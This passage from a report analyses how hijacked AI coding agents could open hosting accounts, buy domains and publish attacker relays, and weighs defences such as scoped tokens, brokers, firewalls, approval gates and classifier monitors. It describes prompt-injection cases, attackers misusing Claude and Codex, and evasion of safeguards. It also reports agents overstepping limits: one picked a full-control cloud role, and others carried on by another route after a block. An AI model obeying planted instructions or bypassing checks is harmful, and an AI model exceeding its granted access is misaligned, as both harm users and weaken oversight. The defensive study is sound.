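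The phishing domains cost $4.71 on average and the legitimate ones $8.62, according to CADE's *ICANN’s new study examines attacker preferences in domain registration*. Cloudflare's sample price of $8.57 for a .com name is close to the legitimate average, so its prices alone shouldn't attract many criminals. But an agent-friendly registrar also offers automation, and Nosyk's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse* lists unrestricted API access as a place to intervene, along with aggressive discounts and minimal identity checks. Nosyk adds that no single feature is decisive and that stricter checks may put off legitimate customers.

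The study explains where criminals choose to register domains. It doesn't show how many they would buy if every registrar became stricter at once, since some of the abuse that a strict registrar avoids probably moves to a laxer one.

### The computation behind a temporary account

Cloudflare doesn't check an email address, phone number or card when it creates a temporary account. It relies instead on proof-of-work, a rate limit and some checks it doesn't describe, and it restricts what the account can do and how long it lasts.

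The proof-of-work uses SHA-256, a function that turns any data into a 32-byte value that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. Cloudflare sends a random starting value, and Wrangler applies the function to it, then to each successive result. In the example in Cloudflare's August 2026 documentation, the chain has 16 million steps, divided into 8,000 segments of 2,000. Wrangler returns the values at the start and end of each segment, probably so that Cloudflare can check a few segments without repeating the whole chain.

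Each step needs the result of the one before, so an attacker can't finish a chain sooner by splitting it across processors. But the attacker can run a separate chain on each processor at the same time.

Cloudflare gives no cost per account, but it is easy to estimate. Suppose a rented processor core performs two million steps a second and costs five cents an hour. The cost of one account is then:

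(16,000,000 ÷ 2,000,000) seconds × (5 ÷ 3,600) cents a second ≈ 0.011 cents

Cloudflare's puzzle takes eight seconds to solve, and a thousand accounts cost about 11 cents. To raise the price to one cent per account, Cloudflare would have to make the puzzle 90 times harder, and an honest user with the same processor would wait 12 minutes for an account that lasts an hour. An attacker who uses other people's machines pays nothing, and CloudSEK found one attacker mining cryptocurrency this way. Proof-of-work therefore slows a flood of requests, but it can't make phishing unprofitable.

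The rate limit probably matters more. Cloudflare doesn't publish the number of accounts it allows or explain how it counts them. If it counts by network address, an attacker with many addresses can stay below the limit at each one. Cloudflare may also reject requests that fail "additional abuse-prevention checks". Keeping these checks secret makes them harder to evade but also prevents outsiders from judging how well they work.

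Restricting unclaimed accounts to Cloudflare's own shared domain is useful because they can't put a page at a newly bought address that resembles a bank's, so an attentive visitor may notice that the page isn't the bank's. Cloudflare also limits what the temporary token can do, but it allows a database, which is enough to collect passwords.

By August, platforms could also create temporary accounts for their users through an API. Cloudflare tells platforms not to report that a user has accepted its terms until the user has accepted them. As with Stripe's approval rules, Cloudflare depends on the platform to be honest about this.

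### Whether an hour is short enough

Several researchers have measured how long phishing pages survive, which gives a yardstick for Cloudflare's 60-minute limit on unclaimed accounts.

| What they measured | Duration |
|---|---|
| Median life of a phishing site, *7 Days Later* | 5.46 hours |
| Mean life in the same study | 54 hours |
| Time until a quarter of pages were inactive, Kaspersky | 13 hours |
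| Time until half of pages were inactive, Kaspersky | 94 hours |
| Average time from a campaign's first victim to its last | 21 hours |
| Life of an unclaimed temporary account | 1 hour |

*7 Days Later* followed 286,237 phishing addresses. The mean lifetime was much longer than the median because a minority of sites lasted for weeks. The median was 1.93 hours for sites that hardly changed their appearance and 17 days for those that changed it more than 100 times. Kaspersky's *Powerful but short-lived* (2021) covered 5,307 pages over two weeks. Both studies started timing only after someone had noticed the page, so the full lifetimes were longer.

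The 21-hour figure comes from a study of more than 22 million visits to phishing pages, described in MalwareTips' *Phishing campaigns from first to last victim take 21h on average*. Security organisations detected an attack nine hours after the first victim's visit, on average, and browser warnings took another seven hours to peak. Cloudflare would delete an unclaimed page long before it would usually be detected, but the page may also disappear before anyone has added it to a blocklist or kept a copy as evidence.

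How much an attacker loses when a page goes down quickly depends on the type of fraud. If the attacker sends a million emails, most of the people who open them that evening will find the page gone. But an attacker who sends the link to one victim during a phone call needs the page for only ten minutes.

KnowBe4's *The Unbearable Lightness of Phishing Pages* quotes Kaspersky's researchers, who found that hosting companies' free trials usually last long enough for a phishing page and that criminals simply create a new page when a trial ends. Keeping a page online for a day with temporary accounts would take 24 accounts, which would cost about a quarter of a cent in computation at the rates above. Each new page would have a new address, so the criminal would need a way to direct victims to the current one. The criminal could keep the same page by claiming the account, but that requires signing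 in to Cloudflare and going through the sign-up checks that the temporary account had avoided.

Expiry thus shortens abuse but doesn't prevent it. It helps most clearly with resources that people forget about, such as a test page that an agent published. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Introduces Temporary Accounts for Autonomous Worker Deployment* says that expiry limits the risks from such abandoned resources.

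### The dispute over the April launch

In April, Cloudflare and Stripe announced that agents could open accounts and buy domains. David Shipley of Beauceron Security criticized the move in Computerworld's *Are we ready to give AI agents the keys to the cloud* (2026). He pointed out that security firms and police keep blocking criminals' infrastructure, so criminals have to keep building more, and said that making this faster "is a huge win for them".

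Shashi Bellamkonda of Info-Tech Research Group said Cloudflare was turning every partner with signed-in users into a sales channel, and that the companies involved would need a clear procedure for resolving order and billing problems.

Manual registration forms were never much of an obstacle to fraud. Interisle, a consultancy that studies domain abuse, estimates that malicious actors accounted for 10 to 20 per cent of new domain registrations in 2025, before the launch. Criminals registering domains on that scale had clearly found ways to automate sign-up or pay others to do it. InfoQ quotes a commenter who wrote sarcastically that having to register domains by hand had been "really holding back my ability to commit fraud". InfoQ treats the remark as a warning about abuse, but it can also be read as a defence of the launch.

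This weakens Shipley's argument as it applies to professionals, who already have scripts for buying domains in bulk and would gain little from an agent that does the same. Beginners would gain more, since they could describe the site they want and let the agent choose a host, upload the site and configure the domain.

The launch's defenders can also argue that Stripe's involvement makes criminals easier to trace. A criminal who pays a registrar directly with a stolen card may leave only a false name and a throwaway email address. If he goes through Stripe, one company has his sign-in, his card and his orders from every provider in the catalogue, and it can close his account when a provider reports abuse.

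The usefulness of this trail depends on whose account it leads to. If the criminal used his own card, investigators may find him. If he opened the Stripe account with stolen details, they will find another victim, although Stripe could still link his purchases to each other. If he hijacked the secretary's agent, the secretary's name is correctly on every record. The argument also doesn't apply to the temporary accounts Cloudflare introduced seven weeks later, because nobody vouches for the user until the account is claimed.

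Data on abuse since the launch could help to settle this, but a search found no figures from Cloudflare or Stripe on phishing sites, fraudulent domains or closed accounts that came through either procedure. Cloudflare's announcement covers overspending by an agent but not criminal customers. Stripe's estimate that bad actors make one in six sign-up attempts concerns AI services across its network, so it doesn't show whether agent sign-up has increased abuse.

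### Attackers who ran agents of their own

Investigators have documented several attackers who used agents in 2026. These cases show whether attackers already relied on agents to get hosting and domains.

The first is hackerbot-claw, a GitHub account that presented itself as an autonomous security research agent. Over 37 hours on 27 and 28 February, it attacked open-source projects, including some from Microsoft and Datadog. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, found that the attacker had prepared the infrastructure beforehand. The attacker registered one domain through GoDaddy on 31 January and opened the GitHub account on 20 February. A second domain, which received the stolen data, had its certificates by 24 February.

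Cohen concludes that a human operator chose the targets and used a language model to carry out the attacks. He does not establish who filled in the sign-up forms, but it was more likely the human, since the domain and account existed before the attack.

The keys came from the victims. At Aqua Security, the attacker exploited a flawed automated build to steal an organisation-wide token, which led to credentials for two extension marketplaces. The attacker then published a malicious extension in Aqua's name. It started any coding agents it found on a developer's machine and told them to collect credentials. A later version told the agent to create a repository in the developer's GitHub account and put the stolen data there. That would have been a hijacked agent building something for an attacker, but it may never have worked, because Cohen found no public repositories with the expected name.

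In the CloudSEK case, a Chinese-speaking operator accidentally left his working folder open to the internet, and Panwar of CloudSEK used it to reconstruct the operator's activity from 10 to 28 July. The operator sent tasks to several agents over Telegram and had switched off their approval prompts. He worked from a main server, routed the agents' requests to a Chinese language model through a second server, and used two cloud machines to deploy his cryptocurrency miner. Panwar doesn't report that the agents rented any of these machines.

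An automated pipeline created accounts on websites it had broken into. Panwar counted 12,048 records of compromised WordPress sites, each with a new administrator account. The operator already controlled the sites, so he didn't have to pass sign-up checks to create these accounts. His files also contained working keys and administrator tokens from about 34 confirmed breaches.

The third case began when the owner of a hacked server copied the attacker's files before cleaning the machine. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 agent sessions and breaches of at least 14 companies. The attacker had stolen the agent from a software developer who was running Claude Code on a server rented from Hetzner, a German hosting company. The attacker broke into that server on 2 February and copied the whole installation to another host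 on 16 February. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker's folder held other stolen copies of Claude, so this was probably his usual method.

The attacker often gave vague instructions and let Claude work out the rest. He supplied the targets, goals and credentials, and Claude searched the victims' systems for more keys, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*. Claude produced only nine policy violations in all those sessions and Codex one, mostly because he presented the work as authorised security testing. Both were older models by the time OALABS published.

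| Case | Hosting and accounts | Domains | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| hackerbot-claw, February | Someone opened the GitHub account a week before the attack, probably the human | Someone registered them in advance, probably the human | The agent did much of the work of stealing them, under human direction |
| CloudSEK's operator, July | The human ran the servers; automated tools created accounts on hacked sites | No purchase reported | The agents collected them from victims |
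| OALABS's attacker, from February | The human used other people's servers and agents | No purchase reported | The human supplied some, and Claude found others |

No agent in these three cases is known to have opened a hosting account or bought a domain through a normal sign-up. A fourth investigation, *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, describes similar infrastructure, in which the agents' model traffic passed through a private domain and relays under the operator's handle. These attackers used agents mainly to break in and search for data, and evidently needed more help with that than with getting servers.

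This is only weak support for the launch's defenders. Of the first three cases, only CloudSEK's clearly began after the April launch. These attackers were also discovered because they were careless with their files or worked in public, and those who use agents to buy domains discreetly may be harder to find.

### The rules on verifying registrants

Registrars are the only companies here with specific duties to verify their customers' contact details. ICANN's standard contract with registrars gives them 15 days after a sale to confirm the registrant's email address or telephone number, for example by sending a code that the registrant must return. If nobody responds, the registrar must verify the details manually or suspend the domain. It generally doesn't have to repeat this for details it has already verified. The contract covers endings such as .com and .org, while national registries set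 their own rules for country endings.

Under the rule, an average phishing campaign could end two weeks before the registrar has to confirm anything. An agent that controls a mailbox could also return the confirmation code without human help.

The European Union goes further in NIS2, its 2022 cybersecurity directive. Article 28, *Database of domain name registration data*, obliges member states to require registries and registrars to have procedures, "including verification procedures", that keep registration data accurate and complete. The directive never defines verification procedures, as the DNS Research Federation points out, but one of the directive's recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) offers some guidance.

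SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl domain, complains in *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off* that the article doesn't specify who must verify registration data, what they must verify or how. According to SIDN's *NIS2 and domain names*, the article could be read as requiring anything from a simple email check to proof of identity for every current and new registrant. An agent could pass an email check unaided, but proof of identity would usually require a person with a passport. Taylor and McCarthy report in *NIS2 Cooperation Group guidance* that most states missed the October 2024 deadline for passing their own laws to implement NIS2. The EU guidance they describe recommends checks based on risk, but it isn't binding.

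Some countries are stricter. Denmark's registry, Punktum dk, says in *Implementation of NIS2* that identity must be verified at registration, when a user's details change, and when data looks suspicious or someone sends a well-documented complaint. A registrar that verifies identity itself must confirm the registrant's name, address, phone number and email address.

Germany's NIS2 law took effect in December 2025 without a transition period. webhosting.today's *NIS2 is reshaping hosting whether you are ready or not* (2026) reports that Hetzner has since brought in an identity-verification company to check new customers. Checking new customers wouldn't have stopped OALABS's attacker, who broke into an existing customer's server.

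ICANN's verification rule and Article 28 both concern the registrant's details, whoever or whatever submits the order, and neither deals specifically with purchases by software. Software was buying domains long before coding agents existed, through the systems that registrars provide for resellers. But Openprovider, a registrar that works through resellers, warned them that the new, stricter verification requirements "may break your existing code", presumably because a program written to complete an order at once may now have to wait for a person.

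An agent would have to wait in the same way, which could give the secretary a chance to notice an order she didn't make. But if she has already proved her identity to the registrar, there may be no wait. A hijacked agent that orders a domain in her name would submit her real name, her real address and a telephone number she answers, so the registration data would be accurate and complete, as Article 28 requires.

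## Limiting what an agent may obtain and spend

Sign-up checks do little to stop an order that uses the secretary's real details, so she also needs limits on what her agent can access and what it may do without asking.

Suppose the agent is adding a table of membership fees to the club's site when it reads a planted instruction to publish a relay. The instruction includes a token for a throwaway hosting account that the attacker opened, as Baker assumed in the Origin experiment. In a variant, the attacker supplies no token, and the agent has to get hosting through the secretary's signed-in Stripe session.

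### Narrow, short-lived tokens

A narrow token permits a few actions on a few resources. If the secretary's agent has a token that can only upload to the booking site, someone who takes over the agent can deface the site but can't use the token to start a server or issue another key. If the token also expires after an hour, a copy in last week's session log no longer works.

An agent can easily end up with more access than its task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which Claude had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full control of the cloud account, but an automated check stopped it. People are tempted by broad roles too, because a task then never fails for lack of permission. With a narrow token, the agent stops whenever it needs more access, and someone has to decide whether to grant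 it.

Short token lifetimes prevent a thief from using a stolen token after it expires, but a hijacked agent can act within minutes. Ganesan also recommends tying each token to a private key on the agent's machine, so that a copied token doesn't work elsewhere. A hijacked agent can still use the token because it runs on the machine that holds the key.

None of this stops the relay when the attacker supplies the hosting token, because the upload then uses none of the secretary's own tokens. In the variant, narrowing her tokens helps only if her Stripe session is narrow too, since that session can fetch a new token from any provider in the catalogue.

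### A broker that keeps the secret

A credential broker is a program outside the agent's reach that holds the real secret and adds it to outgoing requests. The agent receives only a placeholder, so it can't reveal the secret if it is hijacked. Terok, an open-source environment by Vyskočil and colleagues, stores keys this way, including the agent's key to its own language model.

A hijacked agent can still ask the broker to use the secret, so a rule that restricts only the destination is too loose. If the broker adds a GitHub token to every request for GitHub's API, the agent can post private code on a public GitHub page. Zhao's Aegis OS therefore checks the type of request and the path within the site as well as the domain. It also searches web addresses and message bodies for anything that looks like a key.

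This protection takes the user time to set up, because each service needs its own rules and a new feature may need another. A broker also doesn't protect against the attacker's token, which is already in the text the agent has read. Zhao's search for keys would probably miss that token too, since programs usually send such tokens in a request's header.

### Isolating files and processes

Isolation means running the agent in a container or virtual machine with only the files it needs. A program running inside can't open the user's cloud profile or browser sessions because they aren't there. Vyskočil and colleagues first thought a container would be enough, then found that they also needed a firewall, a credential vault and a "git gateway". The gateway is a local copy of the project's repository that the agent can change freely, and the user decides which changes to forward to the real one.

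Aegis OS applies the same idea to files on the user's machine. The agent works on a private copy of the project and needs approval only to write its changes back. The user can allow these writes for an hour, but changes to build scripts and deployment instructions need new approval every time.

Zhao used 80 attacks to compare Aegis OS with a sandbox modelled on those built into Claude Code and Codex. With network access on, 68 attacks succeeded against the sandbox and none against Aegis OS. The total exaggerates the danger from outsiders, because 20 of the attacks involved agents overwriting one another's edits. The credential tests are more useful here. In the sandbox, 4 of 10 attempts to read credentials succeeded, as did all 10 attempts to send a token to an outsider. Turning off the network stopped the agent from sending tokens, but also from installing packages.

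Zhao wrote both the attacks and the defence, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Zhao also discloses that an early Linux version passed two groups of tests only because a fault hid every workspace from the agent.

The agent could write the relay's code inside any of these sandboxes, because it is an ordinary project file. If the club's site publishes automatically from the reviewed repository, the gateway keeps the relay from going live until the secretary has looked at it. If the agent uploads the relay directly to the attacker's account, isolation helps only by restricting the agent's network access.

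### Limiting outgoing connections

A firewall for agents usually blocks every destination except those on an allowlist. Terok starts with a short list and shows a desktop notification when the agent tries to reach anything else. The allowlist can stop the relay even when the attacker supplies the token, because the firewall blocks uploads to any host that isn't on the list, regardless of whose account the token opens.

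The protection depends on which domains the list allows. In June 2025, Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* reported a gap in a preset list of 71 domains for installing software in OpenAI's cloud version of Codex. The list included azure.com, and Microsoft lets its cloud customers give their servers names that end in azure.com. The researcher rented such a server, planted an instruction in a GitHub issue and took control of the machine running Codex. OpenAI closed the report as not applicable the same day. Internet access was off by default, so only users who had chosen the preset list or a looser setting were exposed.

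Any list that allows a shared hosting domain also allows every stranger who rents space there. Embrace The Red recommends listing exact addresses, which takes more upkeep because packages come from many places.

Exact addresses solve only part of the problem for an agent that publishes websites. If the club and the attacker have accounts with the same host, the agent needs access to that host's API, which has the same address for both accounts. Many hosts put an account number in the path of each request, so a rule like Zhao's could restrict uploads to the club's account, which a list of domains could not do.

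Stripe Projects creates a similar difficulty in the variant. The agent orders through Stripe, so the firewall detects only a connection to an approved company, even if the order is for hosting from a provider the secretary has never heard of. The firewall could still block the relay when the agent tries to upload it.

An attacker may also disguise the destination. Firewalls often check the site name that a program sends when it opens an encrypted connection. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) warn in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* that on a large network shared by many sites, a program can send an approved name and then request a different site. An approved destination can also have flaws. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face first got out through the service that supplied their packages.

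### A separate identity and a signed mandate

Agents usually sign in as their users, so a user who wants to cut off the agent has to replace her own credentials. An agent with its own identity can have fewer permissions, and the user can revoke its access without locking herself out. This limits what a hijacker gets, though it doesn't prevent the hijack.

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator design, published in November 2026, combines separate identities with keys that nobody can copy. It adapts passkeys, the sign-in keys stored on a person's phone or computer. Each passkey works for only one site, and the browser determines which site the user is on, so a fake page can't collect a usable login. Passkeys need a person's touch or glance each time, which is impractical for an agent that makes hundreds of requests.

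The authenticator is a program that runs separately from the agent and uses the machine's secure hardware. If the club's database company supported it, the process would work as follows.

1. The authenticator creates a key for that company inside the hardware. The key can't leave.
2. The secretary sees a draft mandate in plain language. It names the agent, the services it may use, the actions it may take, the actions that need fresh approval and an expiry date.
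3. She signs the mandate with her own passkey, and the company stores the agent's key as a separate credential linked to her account.
4. When the agent wants to do something, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request if the mandate allows it.
5. For an action that needs fresh approval, it sends a summary to her phone. Her passkey signs that one action, so nobody can reuse the approval for another.
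6. The company checks both signatures and issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

The harness, not the model, determines which service a signature is for, by reading it from the live connection, much as a browser does for passkeys. If a planted instruction sends the agent to an imitation of the database company's site, the authenticator has no key for that address and cannot sign. An agent can pass work to another agent only under a mandate no broader than its own.

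Services can also set rules based on how well the hardware protects the key. Ganesan defines four levels, from keys in ordinary software to keys in a protected environment that also isolates the agent's code. For example, a package registry could require the second-highest level and a person's approval before anyone publishes.

Ganesan applied the design on paper to five recorded incidents and judged that it would have blocked three, including Shai-Hulud, and contained the other two. Nobody has built the full system, so there are no measurements of its security or convenience. On most desktop systems it would also have difficulty identifying which program is requesting a signature, and someone with administrator rights could defeat that check.

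The scheme would work fully only if services adopted it. For services that don't adopt it, Ganesan proposes a broker that uses ordinary tokens, which is roughly what Terok already offers.

The relay exposes a gap that better hardware wouldn't close. Ganesan reasons that every request with a credential has to pass through the authenticator for signing. This holds for the secretary's credentials, but the host accepts the attacker's hosting token, a plain string, from anyone. The agent can send it directly unless a firewall forces all its traffic through an approved route. The design is stronger in the variant, because Stripe or the new host would ask for a mandate the secretary never signed.

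### Joining the permission to the object

Norm Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy is capability-based control, in which each request carries its own permission. That permission, called a capability, identifies an object and grants the right to act on it.

In the club's case, the secretary would give her agent a capability to publish to the booking site. If a bug report then contained an instruction to change the members' database, the agent couldn't carry it out, because naming the database doesn't grant the right to change it. With ordinary permissions, naming it would be enough, because the agent would already have access.

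ActiveSecHarness, the system that Hegelich and colleagues propose, uses tokens modelled on macaroons, an existing design in which a holder can narrow a token but never widen it. The issuer starts with a secret key *K* and computes a signature with HMAC, a function whose result nobody can produce without the key or trace back to it. Each added restriction *r* produces a new signature from the previous one:

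*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)
*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *r*₁)
*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *r*₂)

An agent that holds *s*₁ can add the restriction "this site only" and pass *s*₂ to a helper. The helper can't remove the restriction, because that would require computing *s*₁ from *s*₂. The issuer knows *K*, so it can recompute the chain and check it.

Capabilities fully solve the confused deputy problem only if each request comes with its own. A coding agent often receives all its permissions when a session starts and then decides which to use, and a planted instruction can influence that decision. Giving the agent a new set of capabilities for each task reduces the problem, but requires working out beforehand what each task will need.

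The attacker's hosting token also fits the definition of a capability, since it identifies an account and grants the right to publish there. It arrives with the request, and the agent isn't confused about whose authority it is using. But the agent also uses the secretary's computer and network connection, so network access has to be a capability too. ActiveSecHarness checks network connections as well as files and programs.

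Hegelich and colleagues tested the system on 252 prepared cases. It blocked 94 per cent of the attacks at first, and all of them after an audit of the gaps, without refusing any harmless actions. A small language model acting as a judge blocked every attack but also refused 98.3 per cent of the harmless actions. That result is weak evidence about larger judges, which can be far more selective.

### Attacks made of harmless steps

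Most of these controls examine one action at a time. Shah and Kathrotia studied attacks in which every action looks acceptable by itself. In their basic example, one tool checks a project's settings and writes a report, and a second tool sends reports to the team. The first can't use the network, and the second has no permission to open the settings file. If an agent runs them in turn, the first copies passwords from the settings file into its report, and the second sends them off the machine.

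Three Gemini models received 360 attack tasks involving 32 ordinary developer tools. Some tasks came as routine work orders and others as instructions hidden in files. Without protection, Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 72.9 per cent of the attacks, Gemini 3.7 Flash 79.4 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 84.5 per cent. The newer models were better at carrying out plans with several steps, which helped attackers as well as users.

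Five scanners that inspect tools individually found nothing wrong with any of the 32, and each tool was in fact harmless on its own. This shows that a company can't make an agent safe by approving its tools one by one.

The agents succeeded in nearly all attempts to steal credentials or alter a deployment process, but in only 2 of 35 attempts to set up a hidden channel out of the network. Setting up the channel took more steps, and most runs stalled. Publishing a relay is somewhat similar, since the agent has to write the code, reach a host and get the result working.

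Shah and Kathrotia's defence, CompGuard, gives permissions to one tool at a time and withdraws them as soon as the tool finishes. It tracks where secrets have been copied, and the operating system enforces the limits on files and connections. CompGuard stopped every attack that attempted a forbidden action, although traces of a secret or a changed file remained in up to 0.8 per cent of runs. Agents solved 98 of 100 ordinary tasks with CompGuard and 91 without it, mostly because the limits cut short aimless runs that would have timed out.

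These are the developers' own tests. The system needs a declared list of permissions for every tool. It runs on Linux, and other operating systems would need different enforcement.

A simpler filter that rejected commands containing forbidden wording did badly. The model often rewrote a rejected command in a form the filter didn't recognise. One type of attack succeeded in 19 of 30 tasks with the filter and 17 without it, though the difference could be chance.

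Hegelich and colleagues found a similar weakness in rules that judge each step separately. They built 12 five-step attacks. Even an idealised policy, based on what each task should involve, missed four of them because every step was within the task's limits. A cruder rule, which locked the agent down once it had read untrusted text, rejected 10 of 12 harmless jobs that began with a bug report. Tracking where each piece of information came from caught all 12 attacks and allowed all 12 jobs, though with so few cases the true rates could be somewhat worse.

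Tracking the club's secrets wouldn't catch the relay, because the relay contains none of them. The agent writes, tests and uploads a file for the relay, as it does for the booking page, and the only visible difference is where it uploads the file.

### Asking a person

A person can judge the destination if the question is clear. It makes sense to ask before opening an account, making a payment, changing DNS records or publishing to a new place, because each has effects outside the user's machine. A DNS change costs nothing but deserves as much care as a payment, since it can send the club's visitors to someone else's server.

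*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for approving an agent's action: a hijacked agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that follows. European payment rules already require something similar, since a customer's code for an online payment is valid only for the amount and recipient shown. Many agent approvals fail these conditions because the agent writes the request being approved. Stripe's Link partly shares this weakness.

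In their own system, a separate gateway turns the agent's request into a fixed description and writes the approval card from it. The user's phone signs that description, and the gateway carries out only the version it stored.

In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the hijacked agent added an outsider as a hidden recipient. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the email when they saw the agent's description of it, but refused when they saw the gateway's card, which listed both recipients. Across all the attacks, the card raised the models' detection rate from 30 to 98 per cent. They also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

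Kodathala and colleagues tested no human approvers, so these figures don't show how well the secretary would do. They also found that sending the request to a phone had no measurable benefit over a trustworthy prompt on the same computer. That finding may not hold if the computer has malware on it, as in Baker's scenario, because the malware could interfere with the prompt.

If an agent controls the browser, an approval page there doesn't ensure that a human approves the access. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), text planted on a page led Claude Haiku 4.5 to grant access that its task had never mentioned in all 30 runs without a defence. Adding a request to review the details before approving made no difference. A separate gate stopped all 30 attacks and still let the agent complete the grants its task authorised. An older OpenAI model, gpt-5.4, approved the access in 4 of 10 runs, so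 the risk varies between models.

The host can't stop the relay by asking the account's owner to confirm a new site, because the attacker owns the account and will agree. Asking the secretary instead requires a check between her agent and the network.

### When people stop reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and the rate was 97 per cent in a later count. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve.

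An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 provides better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the commands shown early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Real users may be more careful, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But the lower refusal rate later in sessions is hard to explain without fatigue.

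Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make developers much more careful when they approve an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who had heard of security incidents did this more often than those who hadn't. Perhaps heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but the survey can't separate the effect of heavy use from that of hearing about incidents.

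*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, which skips the prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise finds that most prompts in commercial products show only the command, on a single line.

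A hijacked agent can also cause fatigue deliberately by flooding the approver with requests. Kodathala and colleagues found that none of the seven agent systems they could test limited the number of approval requests within a run. Their own system had a limit, but flooding still succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time with a simulated human approver.

### Fewer questions, or a different reviewer

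One way to reduce approval fatigue is to let the agent work freely in a confined space and ask only when something leaves it. Zhao applied several sets of rules to logs of 52 real coding sessions. Asking before every change would have produced 14,974 prompts, about 288 a session, while Aegis OS's rules would have produced 315, about six a session. In the testers' experiment, vigilance was very low after 50 prompts, so if asked before every change, most people would have stopped paying close attention less than a fifth of the way through a session.

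An agent can also ask users to approve a plan instead of each command. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely concerned the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that people were reading the plans. However, a plan approved at the start can't cover an instruction that the agent reads later.

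Anthropic uses a second model, a classifier, to review an agent's risky actions. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have run in this "auto mode". The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read, so neither can influence its decision. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Human review would have added very little, since people caught only six commands that the classifier missed.

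Anthropic reports weaker results on harder cases. The classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what its user wanted. In most of the missed cases, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. Anthropic says auto mode could be a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and advises against relying on it alone for important systems. Researchers at the AI Now Institute also got a hostile program past auto mode.

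A classifier like this might well stop the relay. The secretary's request for a table of fees doesn't authorise publishing anything with an unfamiliar host, and Anthropic's default rules cover data sent to a service the user never named. Nobody has reported testing that case. After a block, the agent tries something else, and the user gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported that, after they had personally refused several requests, the agent likewise carried on by another method, and they couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

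Approval fatigue should be easier to avoid for provisioning than for coding in general. A tennis club opens perhaps two or three accounts a year and buys one domain, so requests to approve these would be rare enough to get the secretary's attention. Publishing happens more often, but she could approve the first upload to each account and let later updates through. She would then be asked about the relay, because its account would be new to her. She would have a fair chance of refusing it if the approval card named the host and the account, but a poor one if the card showed only a command.

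The table sets each defence against the four stages. "Attacker's token" means a hosting token that comes with the planted instruction.

| Defence | Obtain a credential | Open an account | Pay | Publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | Limit what a stolen token can do and for how long | Help if no token or session can create accounts | Help if no token or session can buy | Confine uploads to permitted sites; no effect on an attacker's token |
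| Credential broker | Keeps the secret from the agent | Refuses to use the secret outside its rules | Refuses to use the secret outside its rules | Withholds the user's secret from other hosts; no effect on an attacker's token |
| Isolation of files and processes | Hides the keys on the user's machine | Helps if it also hides signed-in sessions | Helps if it also hides signed-in sessions | Helps if the site publishes only from a reviewed repository |
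| Limits on outgoing connections | Block the sending of stolen keys to unlisted addresses | Block unlisted providers, but not orders through Stripe if Stripe is listed | Block unlisted sellers, with the same exception | Block unlisted hosts whoever owns the token; weak if the list includes the attacker's host |
| Agent Authenticator (not yet built) | Leaves no reusable key to steal | Needs a mandate that the user has signed | Can require approval of each payment | Can require approval at services that adopt it; no effect on an attacker's token |
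| Capability-based control | Gives the agent only the rights for its task | Needs a specific right to open accounts | Needs a specific right to pay | Stops an attacker's token only if network access also needs a capability |
| Approval outside the agent's tools | Can precede each new credential | Works if the user reads the request | Works if the request shows the true seller and price | Works on an attacker's token only if the check is on the user's side |

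## Finding, shutting down and answering for what an agent created

If the relay goes online anyway, the secretary may first hear of it from a bill, an abuse complaint or an email about events months earlier, like those OpenAI sent to some organisations in 2026. She then has to find everything the agent created, shut it down and settle who is responsible for it.

### Where to look

The best place to start is the agent's transcript, which logs its messages, its commands and their output. She should copy it first, since anyone who controls the agent may be able to alter files on her machine. The commands are more reliable than the agent's explanations of them. In the Origin experiment, for example, Codex described the relay as required project setup. But if the agent ran a script that fetched more commands from elsewhere, as in Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration, the transcript may show little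 more than the script's name.

Providers' logs of new accounts, tokens and uploads can fill some of these gaps, although many of them record the agent's actions under the user's name. WorkOS advises services that adopt auth.md to log nine kinds of event, including each registration, token, claim and revocation. It also suggests marking resources that an agent created. If an agent company vouched for the user, the log should record the agent's platform and an identifier that investigators can match with the agent company's records. Each service decides how much of this its customers can see.

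Stripe tells platforms that a connection to a provider belongs to the whole account, and several projects can share it. The agent may have started a separate project for the relay, so the secretary should check every project and linked provider.

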